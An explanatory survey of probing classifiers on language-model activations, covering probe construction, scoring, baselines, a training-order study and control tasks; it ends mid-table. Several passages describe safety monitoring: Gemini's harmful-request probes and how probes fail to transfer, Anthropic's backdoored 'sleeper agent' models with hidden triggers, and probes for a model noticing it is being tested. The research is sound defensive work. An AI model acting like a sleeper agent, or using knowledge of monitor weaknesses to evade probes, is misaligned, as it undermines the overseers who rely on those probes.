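# Probing Transformer Representations: What Probes Read Out and How Context Changes It

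## Transformer representations and what probes ask of them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, without changing the network, to find out whether those activations carry a particular piece of information. The information may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or something an overseer would like to check, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Most networks that researchers now probe are Transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other large language models.

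### From tokens to a prediction

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

A program called a tokeniser first cuts this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, each vector has 4,096 entries. Models like Llama bring in word order later, so at this point the two occurrences of "the" have identical vectors, and the vector for "is" is the same as in any other text.

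A model that stopped here could predict very little. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this case, a Transformer with no layers. Such a model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Almost anything can come after "is", and the word "Dallas", one position earlier, cannot affect the prediction.

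Layers supply the connection. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, then processes the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, and the running total for a token is its residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

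$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ holds one vector per token. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, and a probe takes activations as input.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a set of non-negative weights $A_{t,t'}$, which sum to one, over that position and all earlier ones. It then adds to the residual stream at $t$ the sum

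$$\sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V\, h_{t'},$$

where the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. A head that gives "Dallas" a large weight at the position of "is" thereby puts something about Dallas into the vector for "is". In language models of this kind attention runs only backwards, so the activation for a token can depend on the text before it, its context, and never on the text after it.

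After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector for "is" by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "Austin" has the highest.

Answering "Austin" seems to require Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt. To look for Texas inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", units that often each represent one recognisable concept. Features for Texas were active on the Dallas prompt, and they fed into features that promote the answer "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

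### Weights and activations

The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. But the model computes new activations for each text, and changing one early word can change the activation of every token after it.

The information a probe finds in an activation can come from the weights, the prompt, or both. The model learns during training that Dallas is in Texas and stores this in its weights. If a prompt begins "Mira put the red key in the third drawer", any trace of the key's location in later activations must come from the prompt, because training could not have supplied it. Most cases combine the two sources. On the Dallas prompt, the city comes from the context and the state from the weights, but the activation shows only the result. If the prompt had first stated that Dallas is in Texas, a probe that reads "Texas"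 off a later activation could not by itself distinguish recall from copying. Researchers who want to study stored knowledge therefore have to control what information the context provides.

### Probes and how researchers score them

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general definition. A trained model $f$ has an internal representation $f_l(x)$ of an input $x$ at layer $l$. A probing classifier $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, and researchers train $g$ on examples labelled with the correct $z$. For instance, $f$ might classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, while $g$ predicts from $f$'s middle layer whether each word is a verb.

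A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, $s = w \cdot x + b$, and predicts yes when $s$ is above a threshold, usually zero. With activation $x = (2, -1, 0.5)$, weights $w = (1, 0.5, -2)$ and offset $b = 0.2$, the score is $0.7$, so the prediction is yes. Moving the activation to $(3, -3, 0.5)$ leaves the score at $0.7$, because the move is perpendicular to $w$. The score depends only on the activation's position along the direction of $w$. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one set of weights for each value. Reading directions rather than single coordinates suits the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour, so no coordinate has a special meaning of its own.

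An MLP probe puts one or more layers of neurons between the activation and the score, so it can detect patterns that no single direction captures. Suppose a property holds at the points $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and fails at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. For any linear probe, the two scores in each pair add up to $2b$, so they cannot both be positive for the first pair and both negative for the second. Two neurons are enough, since $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ equals 2 at both points in the first pair and 0 at both points in the second.

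A probe can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers score it on held-out data that was not used in training. The choice of held-out data also matters. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, using 450 prompts in which alarming words occur on both sides ("How can I kill a Python process?" against "How can I kill a person?"). He sorted the prompts into eight groups, each pairing a type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. A random split would have put the same kinds of wording in both the training and test data.

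Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, and it means little without knowing how well guessing would do. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a model's activations. If the nine are equally common, guessing scores about 11%, so an accuracy of 50% would be a strong result. On a yes-or-no question with balanced classes, 50% is no better than guessing. If 90% of the test words are nouns, a probe that always answers "noun" reaches 90% without using the activation.

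AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports weak results for ten probes meant to detect when a model takes its input to be a test. At the position where probes worked best, just before the model begins to reason, the strongest probe reached a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, which means ranking a random positive and negative example correctly about two times in three.

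A probe's accuracy can fall while its AUROC stays the same. For example, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the ranking of the examples, so it doesn't change AUROC. But if the threshold stays at zero, the probe may now classify nearly every example as positive, and its accuracy on a balanced test set would then fall to about 50%. A probe can fail this way when it is applied to a different kind of text.

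### From word vectors to deployed monitors

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors (fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that earlier language systems used) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi and colleagues did the same with the hidden states of a translation network, to find out what syntax it had learned from translating. Several groups probed vectors for whole sentences between 2016 and 2018.

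The name "linear classifier probes" comes from research on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network to take readings without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, probes after the first block of layers got 94% of held-out images wrong. The error fell at almost every block, reaching 31% after the last. They also noted that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, so a probe at any layer can look for information about any factor, an idea that most later probing relies on.

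*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Checking every request with a second language model of similar size could double the cost of serving requests, whereas a probe adds only a few multiplications because it uses activations the monitored model already computes. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of requests with the least decisive probe scores on to Flash lowered the error further, though the error bars are wide.

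Probes also have uses outside safety monitoring. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes probes that predict, while a model is still writing a mathematical solution, whether its final answer will be right. In 2024 Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. The probes predicted with an AUROC above 99% when such a model was about to switch to its harmful behaviour, although the researchers had built them from generic question-and-answer pairs that mentioned neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

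### What a probe's success leaves open

A probe that succeeds gives fairly direct evidence that the property can be decoded from the representation. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe was too simple to extract it.

A probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned. Alain and Bengio found a version of this problem in a network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, when the network's weights were still random, probes inside it cut the error from 8% to 2%. The random transformations happened to make the images easier to classify, and the probes learned the rest from their labels. Later researchers developed control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones to measure how much a probe can memorise on its own.

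A probe may also succeed by detecting surface wording, which a tool that needs much less compute could do. Tsatsos compared his probes with classifiers given only the prompt text. On the 450 prompts with matched vocabulary, the probes outperformed the classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful in one benchmark.

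Finding out whether the model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an activation can contain information that plays no part in the output. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on California features, which they had identified on a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A probe that read "Texas" from the same activations, however accurately, could not have established that the answer depended on it. Because they intervened in the original model, this is good evidence for the Dallas prompt. It is weaker evidence about prompts in general, since the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

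A probe's reading may not mean the same thing in another context. If Mira moves the key to the first drawer, the key's location changes, and a sound probe should report the new one. But the text before a token might instead change the encoding, which is how the activations represent the location. A probe fitted in a different context would then misread the location, even though the activations still contain that information. In some cases the prompt even defines the structure that the activations come to reflect, which researchers call an in-context representation.

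Probes fairly often fail to transfer. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do not work well on long ones. One of the directions tested in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reached an AUROC of 0.931 on a benchmark of reasoning problems but fell below 0.5 on ordinary chat, where it ranked examples worse than chance. But a probe can still work after a large change in the activations. Tsatsos fitted probes to four models and applied them, without refitting, to versions of those models that had been trained further. The change in weights had rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. On the matched prompts, the AUROC changed by at most 0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the size of that change.

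## How a linear probe is built and what it finds of stored knowledge

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide which examples to label and what to compare the probe's score with. Probes are often trained to predict whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the steps below mostly follow that case.

### Building the probe

The builder of a linear probe first collects equal numbers of examples with and without the property being probed, as alike as possible in other respects. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its outputs, uses one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, taking the incorrect one from the model's own attempts where possible.

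Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, warn that a probe trained on invented wrong answers might learn to detect improbable text, because a model often assigns such answers a very low probability. If the probe were trained instead on whatever the model generates, labelled right or wrong, most wrong answers would come from questions the model can't answer, and the probe might learn to recognise those questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore train mostly on questions the model gets right when it always picks the most likely token, and they pair each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They don't test whether either problem arises in practice.

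A probe's labels also determine what it measures. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model chooses. The second probe is more accurate, often above 90%, but its accuracy is little evidence of factual knowledge.

The builder next chooses which token position the probe reads. A probe for whether an answer is correct usually reads at the answer's last token, when the model has processed the whole answer. A probe for a property of Paris can read at the token "Paris". Some probes use every position, such as the simplest one that Kramár and colleagues tested, which scores each token and averages the scores.

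The builder then runs the model over every example and records the residual stream at that position after each layer. With 2,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B yields 32 tables, one per layer, each with 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Builders commonly standardise each column to mean 0 and variance 1, using only the training rows.

For each layer, the builder fits a logistic regression. With activation $x_i$ and label $y_i$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), the probe assigns example $i$ the probability

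$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x_i+b)}},$$

and the fitting procedure looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. Probes need it because activations often have more coordinates than there are examples. With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without the penalty, scaling up the weights of a perfect boundary would always lower the sum further, so there would be no best solution. For a property with many possible values, such as the continent a city is in, the probe uses the softmax version of the same formula.

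With one probe per layer, picking the one with the highest test score would inflate the result. If the activations contained nothing useful and the test set had 100 examples, each probe's accuracy would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 32 independent probes would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

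Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by picking the layer on a separate development set of about 200 questions, then scoring the probe on about 1,700 test questions. With less data, cross-validation serves the same purpose. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, split their examples into ten parts and test on each in turn, choosing the layer with a five-way split of the other nine. The held-out score should come with its chance level and a measure of how much it varies between splits.

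### The difference-of-means probe

A simpler method needs no optimisation. The builder averages the activations of the positive examples to get $\mu_+$ and those of the negative examples to get $\mu_-$, and uses the difference as the direction:

$$\theta=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad s(x)=\theta\cdot x-\theta\cdot\frac{\mu_++\mu_-}{2}.$$

The subtracted term is the threshold. It puts the boundary halfway between the two means, so a positive score means "yes".

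Suppose activations have two coordinates. Two true statements lie at $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and two false ones at $(-1,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The means are $\mu_+=(2,1)$ and $\mu_-=(-2,1)$, and their difference, $\theta=(4,0)$, gives the probe's weights. The midpoint of the means is $(0,1)$, so the threshold is $4\cdot 0+0\cdot 1=0$. A new statement at $(2,5)$ scores $4\cdot 2+0\cdot 5=8$, so the probe classifies it as true. The 5 doesn't affect the score because all four fitting points have the same second coordinate, which makes its weight zero.

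Logistic regression finds the same direction here. With $\lambda=0.1$, the weights are about $(1.3, 0)$ with no offset, and the new statement gets a probability of about 0.93. The two methods give different directions when the classes are stretched out along some direction. The difference of means ignores that spread, while logistic regression can tilt its boundary to avoid a noisy direction. But the difference of means is much less prone to overfitting a small training set.

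*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes another probe built only from class means. Its score is the activation's cosine similarity with $\mu_+$ minus its cosine similarity with $\mu_-$. For the point $(2,5)$, the score is about $0.75-0.08=0.67$, which also means "true".

### Baselines

The simplest baseline is a classifier that always gives the most common answer. Mehri and Schütze subtract this baseline from every score. They also average accuracy over the possible answers, so a common answer counts no more than a rare one.

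A classifier trained on the input text alone is a tougher baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identifies the emotion in a short description with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten emotions. A classifier that uses only the words in each description, weighting rare words more heavily than common ones, gets 54.6%, so the probe scores about nine points higher than word counts alone. The same probe trained on the embeddings, before any layer has run, gets 54.5%.

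Text classifiers vary in strength, and a probe looks good when compared with a weak one. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, uses three text classifiers: one built on character sequences, one on words and word pairs, and one on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. It also runs a probe on the averaged input embeddings. When Tsatsos probed for harmful requests, the strongest text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters.

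The remaining baseline is a network with the same architecture and random weights. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) compares each of its probes on Mistral-7B, an open language model, with a probe fitted to a copy with random parameters. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), probes on a small story-writing model with re-initialised weights still beat chance and reached about 40% of the accuracy of probes on the trained model, because random matrices still carry the identity of the words forward. Comparing a probe with this baseline measures what training added to the activations, but the text classifier is still needed because it may do better than a random network. With shuffled training labels, the probe in *From Encoding to Generation* got 10.6%, about the same as guessing.

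Text-only baselines have changed the interpretation of a well-known result. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2, an earlier Meta model, to predict where places are and when historical figures died, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model represents the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with older, fixed word vectors, which reflect the words that tend to appear near each word. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so that places sharing a name, such as Paris, had separate vectors. The table shows his results on the same held-out names. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average gives 0.

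| Input to the probe | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, place | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

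Llama-2 clearly outperforms word vectors, mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A predictor given only the country would reach 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only about 0.35. Barenholtz says the comparison with Wikipedia vectors isn't quite fair, because they come with the right place already identified, while a language model has to work that out from the name. Still, the vectors show that a high $R^2$ on coordinates is possible without any processing of context.

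### *Fresh in Memory*: reading the order of training

Models learn most of their stored knowledge from huge collections of text, so nobody knows exactly when or how a model learned a given fact. In *Fresh in memory* (2025; ICLR 2026), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger avoided this problem by teaching a model new facts in an order they chose. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, so that nothing learned earlier could help. Each alias came with four questions and answers, such as when the person was born. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, on one group after another, making five passes through each group's data. In a second version, the aliases were phrases like "prickly cyan mouse" and the wording varied much more.

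They then asked the finished model a kind of question it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as what an alias means. For each group, they averaged the layer-13 activations at the last token of the question into a centroid. When they projected the six centroids onto a plane, the points lay on a straight line in the order of training. One axis of that plane was the average difference between the first and sixth centroids, which more or less guarantees that those two end up far apart, but not that the other four fall in order between them. Every other pair of groups also gave an axis with the correct order, except the first and second groups and the second and third, which put a few neighbouring centroids the wrong way round.

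Four fine-tuning runs, with different aliases and test questions, gave roughly parallel lines. The researchers suspect the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning. The straight line is partly an artifact of the projection, since the centroids curve slightly in the plane that captures most of their spread. That plane accounts for only about 1% of the variation among individual activations, so the groups overlap heavily.

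Despite the overlap, logistic-regression probes could tell the groups apart. They were trained on 80% of the aliases in two groups and tested on the remaining 20%, so memorising aliases could not help. Probes separating the first group from the sixth were right more than 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for groups closer together in training, and lower for neighbouring groups trained early than for those trained recently. With the more natural aliases, the best probes were about 80% accurate. Accuracy was about 85% for Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. The headline figures come from the layers and positions where probes worked best, but with about a thousand test aliases per comparison, that choice should inflate them by only a percentage point or two.

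It is less clear what the direction measures. When the researchers retrained the model on one of the earlier groups, that group's centroid moved to the "most recent" end, so the direction doesn't simply track when the model first saw an alias. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five moved its centroid further toward that end. Recency alone can't explain the direction either. After 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, yet a newly trained probe still separated the first from the sixth with about 63% accuracy.

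The study controls unusually thoroughly for simpler explanations. Probes scored 50% on a model that had seen the groups mixed together from the start, on a model with no fine-tuning, and when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. To check whether recently learned aliases just produce longer activation vectors or more confident predictions, the researchers dropped training examples until the two groups matched on six statistics of the activation, including its length and its largest value, and trained new probes on the rest. This lowered accuracy more than training on the same number of randomly chosen examples at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on seven measures of the model's confidence in its next token lowered accuracy at the same two positions, by a larger margin. Matching on statistics from 20 sampled continuations of each prompt lowered accuracy by several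 points at most positions, but fell well short of removing the effect.

*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a short online post, offers a rival account. Using the same Llama model, it fits linear maps from each activation to the score the model gave the current token when predicting it. These maps reached an $R^2$ above 0.6 in the second half of the network, except in the last layer. If the model predicts recently learned text better, a probe for training order might only be detecting how well the model predicted the current token. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had included the probability of previous tokens in one of their matching tests, and it made almost no difference at most positions, which answers the simplest form of this objection.

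A direction that separates aliases the model has seen from aliases it has never seen also puts the six groups in order, and the researchers suggest that both results may reflect some notion of confidence. A graded familiarity signal, stronger after recent or repeated training, fits the evidence better than a record of when the model learned each fact.

### Facts that a model can recall

Mehri and Schütze studied what a probe's accuracy indicates about a stored fact beyond whether the model can state it. They used 70 relations, such as place to continent, and 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each relation, they measured how well a linear probe could read the answer from the activation at the subject's last token, after compressing the activation to 16 numbers. They then made a new relation by replacing each answer with a random word, so that every place in Europe might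 go with "crab" and every place in Asia with "zebra". After fine-tuning each model on some of the places, they tested whether it gave the right word for the others.

The more accurately the probe had read the original relation, the better the model extended the new one, with a correlation across relations of 0.87 to 0.92 in every model. The model's ability to recall the original answers correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74, and this fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when the researchers held the probe's accuracy constant. The probe's three top-ranked answers also accounted for 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' mistakes, against 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. So, at least in these models, we can learn something about the form in which a fact is stored from how well a linear probe decodes it. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't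 make any relation more or less linear to test the effect.

Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe with the model's own outputs. They asked three models with at most 9 billion parameters about four relations (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors) and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For each question, they measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe beat the best score they derived from the model's output probabilities in all 12 combinations of model and relation, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

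One test question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates. The probe's training questions didn't overlap with the test questions, so it could not have learned the manufacturer from its labels.

### Stored facts and computed ones

A probe that correctly labels "Volvo makes the B58" as true doesn't show that the weights contain that fact, because the probe reads an activation computed after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer. The model might have retrieved the manufacturer directly. It might also have combined other things it learned, such as that the B58 is a bus and that Volvo makes buses, and reached a verdict only when the proposed answer appeared. Similarly, a probe might correctly label "38 + 45 = 83"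 as true even if the weights don't contain that particular sum.

Probing at different token positions helps distinguish a retrieved fact from an answer to the question. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) fits one probe at the token that names an entity, to look for the retrieved fact, and another at the end of the question, to look for the finished answer. In Mehri and Schütze's prompt "Paris is located in", the model has not yet read "is located in" when it processes "Paris", so a continent decoded at that token can't be a response to the question. This works only when the subject comes first. Their prompt about the population of the Swedish town Kiruna begins "By number of inhabitants", so the activation at "Kiruna" may already reflect what is being asked.

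Even if a probe correctly predicts the continent from the activation at "Paris", the activation may not store the continent itself. It might hold only that Paris is in France, and a linear probe can learn to map French places to Europe. Barenholtz's results suggest that this happens with coordinates. If the activations identify the country, the probe's weights can turn it into a rough latitude. A good $R^2$ then shows that the model has learned which country a place is in, but the mapping from country to latitude comes from the probe.

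The training-order experiment shows more clearly where the information comes from. The aliases were random, and probes found no signal in a model without the fine-tuning, so the signal must have come from changes to the weights. But no sentence in the fine-tuning data stated which group an alias belonged to, so the model had no such fact to memorise. It produces the signal anew each time it reads an alias.

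## Probe capacity, control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from the labels rather than from anything the network computed. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, most English words nearly always have the same tag, such as determiner for "the" and noun for "committee". If a probe can tell from an activation which word it belongs to, it can tag most text by memorizing each word's usual tag. Activations usually do identify the word, even in a network with random weights. High accuracy would then show only that the activation identifies the word, and the probe would have learned the word's tag from the labels.

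Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. This power, called the probe's capacity, is how complex a mapping the probe could learn by itself.

A binary linear probe on activations with $d$ coordinates can fit every possible labelling of $d+1$ points, as long as the points don't all lie in one hyperplane, but it cannot do this for any set of $d+2$ points. With 1,024 coordinates, it can memorise arbitrary labels for about a thousand words. A newspaper corpus has tens of thousands of distinct words, but the most common thousand make up well over half of the running text, so even a linear probe can label much of the text correctly by memorising. An MLP probe with a thousand hidden units on the same activations has about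 a million weights and can memorise much more.

### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting that figure next to its accuracy. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that is a recurrent network rather than a Transformer. It processes text one word at a time and carries a running state forward, with one network reading left to right and another right to left. It has two such layers on top of word vectors built from each word's spelling. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that linguists have annotated for grammar.

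To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of the Treebank's 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. For example, "run" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, whether it is a noun or a verb there. They drew tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, which keeps the mix of labels about the same. Because the draws are independent, knowing the label of "cat" doesn't help predict the label of "dog", so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

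The control task assigns labels to words, and a word keeps its label in the held-out sentences, so a probe can score above chance by memorising the labels of words in the training data. The best possible score is the share of held-out tokens whose word also occurs in the training data, plus whatever guessing gets on the rest. Researchers often shuffle labels across individual examples instead. This is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but every probe scores at chance, however large its capacity, because nothing it memorises from shuffled labels helps on held-out examples.

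Hewitt and Liang's other task was predicting dependency edges. Each word has a parent, the word it grammatically depends on, and the probe must predict the parent's position. In "The committee approved the new plan", the parent of "committee" is "approved", at position 3. The control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: its parent is always itself, the first word, or the last word. If "committee" gets the last-word rule, its control label is 6 in this sentence and 9 in a nine-word sentence. A fixed random position would not work as a control label because sentences differ in length.

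Selectivity is then the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. The default MLP has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The bilinear probe, used for dependency edges, scores each pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their coordinates.

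| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | Linear, 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | MLP, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
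| | Bilinear, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| | MLP, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP, dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | MLP, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the default linear probe reaches 97.2% accuracy and the default MLP 97.3%. With random labels, the linear probe reaches only 71.2%, while the MLP reaches 92.8%. Because the MLP can memorise random labels so well, its tagging accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's tagging accuracy is better evidence because it memorises much less well.

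The remaining 26 points don't necessarily measure grammar. Real tags are easier to learn than random ones partly because similar words share them, so a probe that has learned that "cat" is a noun may get "dog" right too. Similar words already have nearby vectors at ELMo's input. When Hewitt and Liang put untrained recurrent layers on top of those vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. Most of the selectivity was therefore present without any context from ELMo's trained recurrent layers.

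### Restricting the probe

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting what a probe can memorise. Making the probe very small worked best for tagging. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy by 12 points and its real accuracy by 0.1. Ten units are apparently too few to memorise thousands of unrelated word labels but enough to capture the regularities behind the real tags. The equivalent restriction on the linear probe, letting it read only 10 directions of the activation, lowered real accuracy by 0.2 points and raised selectivity to 33.0. MLP probes with hundreds or a thousand hidden units were common at the time, but they were much larger than this task required.

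Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that logistic-regression probes also use, helped most on dependency edges, where it raised the MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang found that every method that worked did so only for a narrow range of settings, so the right strength was hard to guess in advance.

Dropout was then the most popular way to regularise a probe. It sets a random share of the coordinates to zero at each training step, 40% in the results above. For the MLP taggers it slightly lowered selectivity, because accuracy rose more on the control task than on the real one. This is probably because dropout prevents overfitting to particular training examples, while a memorised word label remains correct in new sentences. A probe can therefore have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still have memorised labels.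 But dropout raised the selectivity of the linear probe, and it raised that of the bilinear probe from 6.6 to 16.7, well above its selectivity with the weight-decay setting that Hewitt and Liang picked.

Training on less data also worked for tagging, but it badly hurt accuracy on dependency edges. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging. Hewitt and Liang chose their preferred settings by hand and scored them on the same development data, so the best selectivities are probably slightly too high.

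Capacity also affects which mistakes a probe makes. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear taggers and ten MLP taggers. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. The Treebank tags it as singular because it is part of a company's name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects a plural ending and a proper name separately and combines them itself. If so, the category "plural proper noun" comes partly from the probe, even though both features come from ELMo.

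A linear probe isn't the right choice for every property. On dependency edges, an MLP with two hidden layers remained more accurate than the bilinear probe after some tuning for selectivity (92.8% against 91.0%), which suggests that a bilinear function can't extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo. Some researchers also object to limiting a probe's capacity at all, on information-theoretic grounds.

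### Why accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Control tasks make it less clear that this is because the first layer represents parts of speech better. The table gives results for the default linear probe, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

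| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
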